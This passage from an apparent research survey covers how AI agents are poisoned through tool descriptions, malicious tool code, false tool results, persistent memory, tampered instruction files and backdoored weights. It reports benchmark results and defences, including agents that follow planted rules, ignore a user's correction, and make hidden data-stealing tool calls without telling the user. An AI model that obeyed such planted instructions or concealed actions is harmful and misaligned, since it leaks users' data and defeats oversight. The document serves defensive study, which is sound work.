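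Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 43.3% of tasks when GPT-4o was the agent's model. The rate was 85% in the travel tasks and 5% in the office tasks. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 10.3%, compared with 61.8% in MCPTox. The success rate therefore depends on the tools, wording and tasks as well as the model.

In Shi and colleagues' GPT-4o results, the attack reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.3% to 54.6% overall, and from 65% to 20% in the travel tasks, although they say that it leaves most of the agent's useful work intact. Unexplained failures may be a sign of poisoning before anyone notices a wrong payment or email.

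Existing defences did not solve the problem. Repeating the user's request after every step did not help, as attacks succeeded 39.2% of the time without it and 43.3% with it. Hiding tools that seemed irrelevant to the task cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 10.3%, but the agent then completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect tool descriptions in advance, it caught all those with blunt commands but missed all those that presented the malicious tool as a plausible helper.

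The defence that Shi and colleagues propose, Tool-Guard, makes the agent plan with separate groups of tools. It keeps an "influenced" group, which is empty at first, and an "others" group, which contains every tool. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The model plans the next call twice. Each time it reads the descriptions of only one group, and it may answer that no tool in the group is suitable.
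2. Tool-Guard picks one of the proposed calls. In most rounds only one group yields a call.
3. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's task, and whether its arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results.
4. If the call passes both checks, the tool runs. If it fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the influenced group and the model plans again.

The tools in the influenced group are usually sound tools that the agent misuses because of another tool's description. In the office assistant, a mail call with an unexplained recipient would fail the argument check, and Tool-Guard would move the mail tool to the influenced group. The model would then plan the mail call without the calendar tool's description in its context, so nothing would prompt it to add the address.

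| Model | Attack success without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 1.0% |

A rate of 1.0% means one successful attack in 97 tasks. With Tool-Guard, an agent used about 1.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent. GPT-4o completed slightly fewer tasks with Tool-Guard when there was no attack (72.2% instead of 76.3%) and slightly more when there was one.

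The checks stop the harmful call, and planning in separate groups lets the agent carry on with the same tools afterwards. With the checks alone, the attack success rate on GPT-4o stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed only 26.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% for the full system.

The separation may not have been strict. The paper's equations describe two planning requests, each with one group's descriptions, but the prompt in its appendix gives the model both groups at once and tells it to choose from only one. If the experiments used that prompt, the model still received the poisoned descriptions, and more of the benefit came from the checks.

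Shi and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to poisoned descriptions staying in the planning context at every step. This could still be consistent with the fading that Zhou and colleagues found, because text can remain in the context without affecting the next choice, and the two attacks had different triggers. Neither study settles how long cross-tool influence lasts in a task of 20 rounds or more.

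### Code that misbehaves behind a correct call

Tool-Guard inspects calls, so it offers no protection when the call is correct but the tool's code is malicious. In the first of the office assistant's four cases, for example, the model calls the mail tool correctly, and the tool's code then adds the extra address.

Attackers did this to real users in September 2025 through postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send mail through the email delivery service Postmark. It was available on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious change, found that the first 15 versions had worked as advertised. The only change in version 1.0.16 was a new line that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the package's developer.

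That version came out on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Koi published its findings eight days later. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package, which impersonated it, and that it had not published its own MCP server on npm. The impersonator had copied the code from Postmark's genuine server and added the malicious line.

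Accounts of the case differ on how the line worked. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the tool "told agents using it" to copy the emails. If so, the tool's description was poisoned, and a model might have ignored the instruction. One passage in Koi's article loosely describes the same thing, with the AI adding the copy because the tool requests it. But Koi's technical findings clearly show that the line was in the program's code, and that the agent could not detect the blind-copy field and saw only a working mail tool. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also attributes the theft to malicious code in the package.

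The harm therefore lay in the code, so a model that ignored every suspicious instruction would still have leaked the same emails. The case was also a rug pull, since the malicious change came after developers had started relying on the package, but comparing the old and new tool descriptions would not have revealed the change. Both Koi and Postmark advised users to check their email logs, where the copies would appear even though the agent's log looked normal.

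Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi suggested 3,000 to 15,000 a day from about 300 organisations, based on a guess that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT says the package was downloaded just over 1,643 times in total before it disappeared from npm. If that is right, 1,500 was probably the figure for one busy week, not a steady rate.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 harmful behaviours that malicious code can carry out in tools that run on the user's own computer. They include stealing, deleting or encrypting files, misusing saved passwords, downloading further programs, slowing the agent down and taking over its computing power. Another is inserting false records into the agent's memory, which poisons the agent too.

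The data such code can reach depends on the agent's permissions as well as on the call. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool does not normally see the user's request or the record of earlier steps unless the agent passes them as arguments. But a local tool inherits the agent's access to the computer's files, which may include the agent's memory, knowledge base and passwords. A local weather tool that receives only a city's name could still read the password for the user's mail account. A tool on a remote server would not have that access, although its operator could keep or misuse whatever the agent sent.

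To test whether existing scanners would detect malicious tools, Hu and colleagues had language models write them for one to four US cents each. They produced 1,300 tools with a single malicious function, 100 for each behaviour, and also built malicious functions into 5,727 genuine tools from public marketplaces. These tools show what attackers could produce, but not how many malicious tools are already in circulation.

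Hu and colleagues then tested general malware scanners, such as VirusTotal, and scanners made for agent tools, including one from Cisco. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. If the operator of a remote tool does not share its code, no one else can scan it.

### A false result that misleads later steps

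Suppose a poisoned calendar tool returns a meeting's attendee list with one false address. The agent copies the list into a call to the mail tool, which is not poisoned, and the tool sends the meeting notes to everyone on the list. If the user then asks for a follow-up meeting, the agent may also invite the false address without calling the calendar tool again. Every step after the first calendar call is reasonable given what is in the agent's context.

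Siu and colleagues point out that a security violation at one step corrupts the context of all later steps, so the agent's actions can go wrong even if nothing else is wrong. The damage normally ends with the session, but it lasts longer if the agent writes the poisoned tool's false result to memory.

A false result can be ordinary data with no instruction in it, such as an address, a price or a message that a file does not exist. Filters that search for hidden commands would miss it. Tool-Guard's argument check would not help either, because it accepts a recipient or account number that appears in an earlier result.

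The log can help distinguish a false result from a poisoned description. In both cases, the stray address is in the arguments of the mail call. With a false result, the address also appears in something a tool returned earlier in the task. With a poisoned description, it appears in the text the tool's server supplied at the start.

An agent often cannot inspect an unfamiliar tool's code, so it tries the tool out and judges it by the results. A malicious tool can behave plausibly in these trial calls, so that the agent comes to rely on it, and do harm only when a later call meets hidden conditions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "cognitive poisoning" in *Trust No Tool*.

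Yan and colleagues built a benchmark for this from 1,753 tasks in five existing test collections. They turned the tasks into 7,012 malicious and harmless variants, and after human review and editing kept 1,970 episodes. Two reviewers checked the 1,753 pairs of malicious and harmless cases. Both accepted 1,496, both rejected 164, and they disagreed about the other 93.

In one example, the agent makes three trial calls to a web search tool. It collects an ordinary response, checks that identifiers and checksums match, and runs a test in an isolated environment. On the final call, the tool does harm only if the call asks for the results to be exported, has cross-checking and citations switched off, and meets one further condition. In the harmless version, the tool looks the same from outside and the task is similar, but the safety settings stay on.

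Yan and colleagues trained language models to decide whether the final call was safe, using both its arguments and the record of the trial calls. Their system, VISTA-Guard, looks for small irregularities in that record, such as warnings, changed identifiers and results that don't match expectations. They scored it with the formula

G = max(0, 100 − 2 × AMR − 1.5 × RNR)

where AMR is the percentage of malicious calls that the system accepts and RNR is the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. A system that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything. The best version accepted 4.2% of the malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of the normal ones, for an average score of 84.2. On cases unlike those in its training data, VISTA-Guard scored only 56.9. Language models without this training did badly when asked to judge the same calls.

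The benchmark tests whether a defence accepts or rejects the final call, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would be deceived. In the search example, the final call also has unusual settings, which a defence could use as a clue. The Postmark package offered no such clue, because an agent would have made the same calls to version 1.0.16 as to the 15 harmless versions before it, and the tool would have reported success each time.

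## How a poisoned agent carries the corruption into later tasks

If the stray address comes from a saved note, that note may be the only suspicious thing in the session where the office assistant sends the copies. The tools are sound and the user's request is ordinary.

### From writing to action

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested an attack that plants such notes in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. In one example, the user gives the agent a document with a biology question and asks for the answer. The document also contains a request, worded as if it came from the user, to remember to invite a certain account to every new calendar event. The attack takes four steps:

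1. **Writing.** The agent answers the question and saves the rule to its memory.
2. **Storage.** The session ends and the document leaves the planning context. The rule stays in memory among the genuine notes.
3. **Retrieval.** In a later session, the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting, and the rule enters the planning context again.
4. **Action.** The agent creates the event and invites the attacker's account as well.

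The attacker acts only once, by publishing the document. Later, the user's own request triggers the harm, and the memory system supplies the instruction. Huang, Zhang and Jia assumed an attacker who could not contact the agent, see its replies or read its memory.

The agent may behave well in the session that poisons it. When Claude Code ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it leaked data in 6.4% of trials while working on the document, but in 70.0% of trials in a new session. Someone who checked only the first session would usually conclude that the attack had failed.

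An attack can break down at several points, because the agent may not save the rule, may not retrieve it, or may not act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, therefore measure three events separately. The agent writes the false memory (W), retrieves it in a later conversation (R) and uses it (U). The probability that all three happen is

P(W, R, U) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(U | W, R)

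The chance that a poisoned memory affects a later task is the chance that the agent writes it, times the chance that it is retrieved once stored, times the chance that the agent uses it once retrieved. This product can be low even when the rate at one stage is high. For example, a saved memory may never reach the model if the retrieval software ranks it too low for the new request (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026). *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark, requires at least one further session after the harmful content arrives, so that later effects can appear.

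Measuring how often an agent saves a rule separately from how often it later follows the rule also shows where a defence works. Huang, Zhang and Jia put a safety reminder before and after the user's prompt. With PDF documents in Claude Code, the reminder cut the share of trials in which the agent saved the calendar rule from 83.3% to 6.7%. But once the rule was in memory, the agent followed it in 96.7% of later sessions, with or without the reminder. The reminder would therefore protect a clean agent from many such documents but do almost nothing for one already poisoned.

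### How harmful content gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- **Direct instruction.** Some text in the planning context asks the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as asked.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model decides what qualifies.
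- **Compaction.** When a conversation grows too long or ends, the agent summarises it into memory. A false claim that appears several times can look important enough to keep.
- **Learned procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a skill to reuse. Any harmful step becomes part of the skill.

Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. In one example, a network guide describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure, and the agent saves this as a fact. The best of four existing prompt injection detectors caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands or repeated claims, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

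Dash and colleagues then built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent does a task involving a poisoned document, message or tool result. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the harmful rule. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the model judges whether the rule has affected the response. The paper's "attack success rate" measures only how often the harmful rule is written to memory, whereas most other studies use the term for the later harm.

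The test compared OpenClaw with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, with both running on GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "both" is the share of all test cases in which the agent saved the rule and later followed it, calculated by multiplying the other two rates.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: written | Used once written | Both | Hermes: written | Used once written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
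| Explicit command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
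| Harmful step in a learned skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, the delayed command got into memory almost four times as often as the explicit one, but the two succeeded about equally often overall. Measuring only whether commands got into memory would have made the delayed one look far more dangerous.

Dash and colleagues say Hermes writes to memory more than OpenClaw because its saving policy is more permissive and it starts compacting memory at only 2,200 characters. They say it uses what it has written more often because its software copies the memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the poisoned entry is in the planning context whatever the user asks. By their account, OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. An investigator would find that call in OpenClaw's log, but would have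 to look for the poisoned entry in Hermes's system prompt.

This explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in many ways and the experiment did not vary those differences one at a time. OpenClaw's low rates may also depend on its version and model. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) write that OpenClaw loads all its persistent files, including the memory file, at the start of every session. When they planted false long-term memories in OpenClaw, four commercial models carried out the harmful action in 80% to 100% of trials.

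### False memories in commercial assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues studied false memories about the user, such as a preference for one brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

One study tried to plant false memories in AI assistants using 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 of them the goal was to change what the assistant said, and in the other 200 to change what it did with tools. The study tested six models with reproductions of commercial assistants' memory designs. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its answers and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Most rates were lower when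 a separate program managed the memory.

The researchers then mixed the false memories with genuine ones and started new conversations on 400 of the goals. Half of the new requests were about the same subject as the false memory, and half were not. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Answers: memory used once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
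| Answers: all three stages, including writing | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1.0% |
| Actions: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Actions: memory used once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Actions: all three stages, including writing | 3.0–66.0% | 0–5.0% |

A poisoned memory can therefore go unnoticed through many unrelated tasks. An investigator who tries to reproduce the office assistant's leak by asking about the weather will probably see nothing wrong.

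The low end of the range in the last row would be misleading without the results for each stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a memory meant to change its actions, but it acted on 60% of those it retrieved for a related request. It was protected mostly by not saving such memories, so it would be much more exposed to an attacker who found another way to alter its memory. How well a model resists saving false memories also depends on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 saved fewer of them when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it a Claude-style or Gemini-style setup, although Claude remained fairly resistant under looser setups.

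Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These results confirm that real products are vulnerable, but they don't show how often an attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment. The counts also cover only whether the assistant saved the memory, not whether the memory affected later tasks.

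### When a stored rule conflicts with other instructions

Xu and colleagues used their test framework, MemFlow, to give agents a stored rule that contradicted the agents' default instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and were built with LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common agent frameworks. The researchers selected 36 tools from each framework's public collection and paired each tool with a "risky" copy that did the same job. The system prompt told the agent to prefer the safe version.

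Xu and colleagues then used an ordinary chat message to ask the agent to save a lasting preference for the risky copy. In most tests, they cleared the conversation afterwards, so only long-term memory could carry the preference into the next task. They also ran the same tasks with no stored preference and with a harmless preference for the safe tool. In both controls, the rate of harmful behaviour was 0% for every model and framework.

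| Test with the harmful preference in memory | Share of trials in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| The same, with 100 harmless memories added (LangChain only) | 91.7–100% |
| Breaking the required order of tools | 52.8–69.4% |
| Choosing risky tools across different kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| Choosing the risky tool after more than 30 rounds | 100% |
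| Returning to the risky tool after a correction | 100% |

Stored rules changed the choice of tool in 91.7% to 100% of cases and the order of tools in 52.8% to 69.4%. The order tests used workflows such as payments, in which the agent should check the risk, verify the user, make the payment and log it. An agent with a stored preference for a faster flow could go straight to the payment. Its log would then contain only legitimate tools, and the sign of poisoning would be the missing checks. Qwen 3.5, an open model that Xu and colleagues tested separately, always chose the risky tool but broke the required order in only 30.6% of cases.

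In the correction test, the user told the agent that risky tools might be unsafe and asked for safe ones. The agent went back to the risky tool in the tasks that followed. The conversation was still running, so the correction was in the planning context alongside the stored preference. But the correction had not changed the memory, and the agent retrieved the old preference again for each new task. If the office assistant's user tells it to stop sending copies, it may agree and then send another copy with the next email.

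These rates are probably near the upper end of what a poisoned memory can do, because the basic system prompt told the agents to read the user's stored preference and follow it. When Xu and colleagues kept that instruction but removed a second sentence that let the preference take priority over default guidelines, the agents still chose the risky tool at least 94.4% of the time. The harmless control shows that retrieving a memory does not by itself cause the harm, but it does not show how agents treat an odd preference when nobody has told them to obey it.

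Two changes to the memory system helped. When the agent summarised conversations before saving them, the harmful preference reached memory in only 61.1% to 63.9% of cases, although it worked every time it was saved. In another test, the researchers stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the agent that the rules took priority. GPT-5 mini then chose the risky tool in at most 8.3% of cases. Gemini still chose it in 63.9% of cases on LangChain and in every case on LlamaIndex, because it sometimes treated a strongly worded preference as a rule.

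### Whether the poison fades

Huang, Zhang and Jia tested how well a poisoned memory keeps affecting an agent after it does other tasks. After poisoning the memory, they had the agent answer one, three or five harmless questions about clean documents, then gave it the request meant to trigger the harm. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the agent leaked data.

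| Later task | Agent | No harmless tasks | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event | Claude Code | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Calendar event | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Email | Claude Code | 93.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Email | OpenClaw | 36.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Shared document | Claude Code | 83.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Shared document | OpenClaw | 73.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
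| Online form | Claude Code | 86.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Online form | OpenClaw | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

All eight rates are lower after five harmless tasks than at the start, and their average falls from about 80% to 67%. The researchers conclude that there is no general decline, since several rates go up and down. Each rate appears to come from 30 trials, so a drop of one or two trials means little, but the drops for email on OpenClaw and for forms on Claude Code are much larger. Most likely, the poison usually survives five harmless tasks but can weaken.

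The experiment does not show whether the weaker agents failed to retrieve the rule or retrieved it and ignored it. Five tasks is also a short test for an assistant that works every day. Even so, waiting clearly does not repair a poisoned agent.

### Altered standing instructions

A memory usually has to match the task before it has any effect. Standing instructions don't, because the harness puts them in the planning context at the start of every session, so the chance of retrieval in the formula above becomes 1. An instruction about outgoing mail still matters only when the agent sends mail, but the model reads it during every task. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) gives an early formal account of attacks that alter the system prompt and notes that one change can affect all later users.

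According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), agents like OpenClaw do not check whether anyone has tampered with the files that hold their instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent also cannot tell a line the user wrote from one a malicious skill inserted.

Altered configuration can act without going through the model. Check Point Research documented a flaw in Claude Code where a malicious software project could add start-up commands that ran before the user was asked whether to trust the project. The planning context may then look entirely normal.

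In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted three harmful rules in the files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. One rule, about a login key, was in a file that loads automatically. The other two were in files the agent had to open itself, after reading a reference to them in the main instructions. The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on spending. The table shows how often the agent followed each rule in ten trials.

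| Planted rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints the user's private login key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install an old package with known security flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

With ten trials per cell, small differences mean little. The rows differ in both the rule and the file, so they don't show which file is more dangerous. GPT-5.2 accepted the rule for the old package but failed to run the installation, so its zero isn't a sign of caution.

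A model can refuse to follow a rule and still leave it in place for later sessions. Opus 4.7 never added the code that prints the login key, but it left the rule in the file in every test with repeated sessions. When it recognised the credit card rule as an attack, it usually warned the user and asked whether to delete it. Caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but the next session might use a weaker model that obeys the rule. GPT-5.2 removed the login key rule in every test, and GPT-5.5 removed it in most.

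A rule can also spread beyond the file where the attacker put it. Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and in all second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to code left in the project from the first session, which made the same code look normal in the second. GPT-5.2 took the instruction to install the old package and copied it into its main instruction file, which loads automatically. An operator who cleaned only the original file would have missed the copy.

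Gadgil and colleagues put the rules in the files directly, because their early attempts to use outside content to make the agents add them did not easily succeed. Wang, Tu and colleagues had much less trouble with OpenClaw, which accepted changes to its identity files in 65.4% to 96.2% of trials, possibly because their requests came through the chat channel that the owner uses.

In one test, the attacker's web address was added to the owner's profile as a backup location. When the user later asked the agent to copy its settings to the backup location, the agent uploaded passwords there. It still treated passwords as sensitive but treated the destination as approved. Across 12 scenarios and four models, poisoned identity files raised the average rate of harmful actions from 24.6% to 64.3%, and poisoned memory raised it to 74.4%. A false address in a profile may be harder to spot than a false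 claim about past events, because no outside record shows whom the owner trusts.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone builds into a model's weights to appear only in response to a trigger, such as a certain word or date. It is in F (the model and its instructions), not in the memory M, so the agent misbehaves at the next trigger even after a memory wipe.

AgentPoison (2024), an early attack, planted malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base, which the agent retrieved when a trigger appeared. The attack did not train the model, so deleting the examples would have removed it. BadAgent, from the same year, put a backdoor in the model's weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), BadAgent succeeded more than 85% of the time, and further training on clean data made little difference. *Security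 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that those experiments used small models and only three kinds of task.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they used as a tool-calling agent. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, particular languages and a formal style of writing. The harmful actions included transferring money, deleting files and emailing an outsider. They measured two probabilities:

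P(S | T⁺) ≈ 100% and P(S | T⁻) = 0%

S means that the agent carries out the harmful action, T⁺ that the trigger is present, and T⁻ that it is absent. The agent almost always carried out the action when the trigger was present and never when it was absent, so testing such an agent without the trigger would not reveal the poisoning.

A date can also trigger a backdoor. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues in which agents behaved correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. After that, in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents made a password-stealing tool call alongside the legitimate one, and they never mentioned it to the user. Standard safety benchmarks missed the backdoor, but monitoring the agents' tool calls could catch it.

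A backdoor can also look like a memory problem. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained a model on 2,500 examples per trigger, using ordinary topic words as triggers, such as "caregiver" and "support" in the same question. When the words appear, the agent looks up its stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a search request, while still answering the question. The attacker can include the trigger words in the reply, which sets off the backdoor again in the next turn.

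The log of such an attack shows the agent reading its memory just before the leak, yet every note in that memory may be genuine. The topic of the request that triggers the leak doesn't reliably distinguish poisoned weights from a poisoned memory, since a poisoned memory also tends to affect only related requests. Testing the agent with an empty memory could also mislead an investigator, because the leak would stop when there was nothing to steal, even if the weights were poisoned. The clean memory used in the test therefore needs to contain some harmless information.

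Removing a backdoor without replacing the model takes further training, and the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues therefore added a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to stop responding to that trigger. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the others. They still found traces of the old trigger inside one cleaned model, although the harmful action had stopped.

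Attackers may no longer need to prepare training data to plant a backdoor. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies how well general-purpose language models can follow plain-language instructions to insert backdoors by editing another model's weights directly. An investigator cannot trace such a backdoor by searching the training data.

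## How tool poisoning and agent poisoning cause each other

A poisoned tool can poison the agent that uses it, and a poisoned agent can bring harmful software into its own setup. In either case, the harm may continue after the operator removes its original source.

### From a tool result to a memory

Suppose the office assistant's calendar tool returns a list of attendees with one extra line, which claims that an archive address receives copies of all meeting mail. The corruption can then pass from the tool to the agent:

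1. The harness adds the whole result, including the extra line, to the planning context.
2. The assistant sends the meeting notes, perhaps with a copy to the false address and perhaps without.
3. At the end of the session, the update step summarises the session record into long-term memory. The summary includes a note that meeting mail also goes to the archive.
4. The supplier repairs the calendar tool, or the office disconnects it. The note stays in memory.
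5. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the note and copies the mail to the attacker.

By the last step no tool is poisoned, and the note may not even mention the calendar.

*MemoryDojo*, which researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft published in November 2026, tests this route. An agent works through a sequence of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging, with one task per session. The researchers add a malicious instruction to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and leave the system prompt, the user's requests and all later tool results clean. Each session starts with a fresh context, so the instruction can reach later sessions only through memory:

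cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ is the retrieve step, U is the update step, and τₜ is the record of session t. For the request xₜ, the agent recalls the memories cₜ from Mₜ₋₁, the memory after the previous session. Since τₜ includes tool results, a single bad result can become part of the memory Mₜ.

Each later session is like a run after the operator has replaced the poisoned tool, so harm in those sessions counts as agent poisoning under the replacement criterion, even though a tool started it.

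The benchmark has 155 task sequences, each 3 to 60 sessions long, and supports five open-source memory systems. The table shows results for the 93 sequences that stay within one area of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Poison retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks with harm | Sequences with any later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
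| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the poison, but they differed greatly in how often they returned it. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions. Graphiti also keeps the full session record, but returns only short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, Graphiti's store contained the malicious instruction word for word, but the facts it returned left it out. An investigator who searched that store would find poison that had no effect on the task.

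Memora can cause the opposite mistake. It may find a harmless fact and then follow a link to the full record of the session the fact came from. If that record contains the poison, the initial search results will look clean even though the poison has reached the model.

The researchers also had a language model reword the instruction to suit each memory system. The rate of harm in later tasks rose to between 9.3% for Graphiti and 46.3% for Letta. In all five systems, this was higher than the rate in the first session, when the tool returned the poisoned result, which ranged from 4.3% to 25.8%. With the original wording, the first session had the higher rate. A tool could therefore pass a test that covers only one session and still poison the agent.

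The poison also spread within memory. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the memory system may save a record of that action as a new entry. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries with the original wording, and 37% to 63% did with the revised wording. Deleting the first bad entry would often leave others behind, and some of them could be dated after the operator removed the tool.

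A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. In another test, the researchers put about 50 such conversations in the memory before the poisoned result arrived, and used tasks from all four areas. Harm then occurred in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. Even so, 45.2% of the runs with Memora included harm in at least one later task, so an agent in daily use can eventually do harm even when the rate per task is low.

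### How the source and the form of storage change the risk

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares tool results with two other sources of poisoned memories: user messages and messages from other agents. Its benchmark has 1,227 manually reviewed cases. In each case, an agent answers the same request once with a clean memory and once after the attacker's content has gone through the memory system.

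The ten agents tested each used a different language model. With clean memory, the agents gave the correct response 94.4% of the time on average. With poisoned memory, they gave the response the attacker wanted 62.6% of the time. This second rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. All ten models are now old, but the narrow range suggests that choosing a different one would not have helped much.

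Tool results and messages from other agents consistently corrupted behaviour more often than user messages did. Gao and colleagues infer that memories from outside sources are the more critical point of attack, but they say little about why. A tool result often contains a plain fact, such as a new server address, so the model may be unlikely to check it later.

The three sets of cases may differ in ways besides their source, which could explain part of the difference in how often the attack works. Reviewers threw out many cases because another agent would be unlikely to share such a memory, leaving 233 cases for messages from other agents, 513 for tool results and 481 for user messages.

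Gao and colleagues also ran every case with three forms of storage. For each request, the agent received only the three best-matching records.

- **Whole messages.** The memory system stores each message or tool result as one record. This form was the most vulnerable, because the planted content stayed intact.
- **Notes and summaries.** The system keeps the original text along with shorter notes and a summary. Summarising weakened some of the planted content.
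- **Separate facts.** The system splits the text into single sentences. This form was the most robust, because the agent often retrieved only part of what the attacker had planted.

MemoryDojo's results fit this pattern. Graphiti and Mem0, which return extracted facts, had the lowest rates of harm in later tasks. Splitting text into facts doesn't prevent poisoning, though. A short false fact, such as a wrong email address, could pass through unchanged.

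An attacker can also spread an attack over several memories. One message might mention a second server, another might say it is faster, and a third might give its address. None of these looks harmful alone, but together they could lead the agent to send data to the attacker's server. Such attacks succeeded in 51.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for a single openly false entry and 76.7% for a rule that applied only under a certain condition.

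Giving less weight to memories from tools and other agents cut the success rate of the spread-out attacks to 17.0%, but only to 71.8% for the conditional rules. A conditional rule is probably still among the best-matching memories when its condition arises, even with a lower weight.

To check that the memories were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from what the agent retrieved and left everything else unchanged. This made between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted responses clean, depending on the type of attack. In those cases the memory was the immediate cause of the harm, whether its content had come from a tool, a user or another agent.

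### From an instruction file to harmful software

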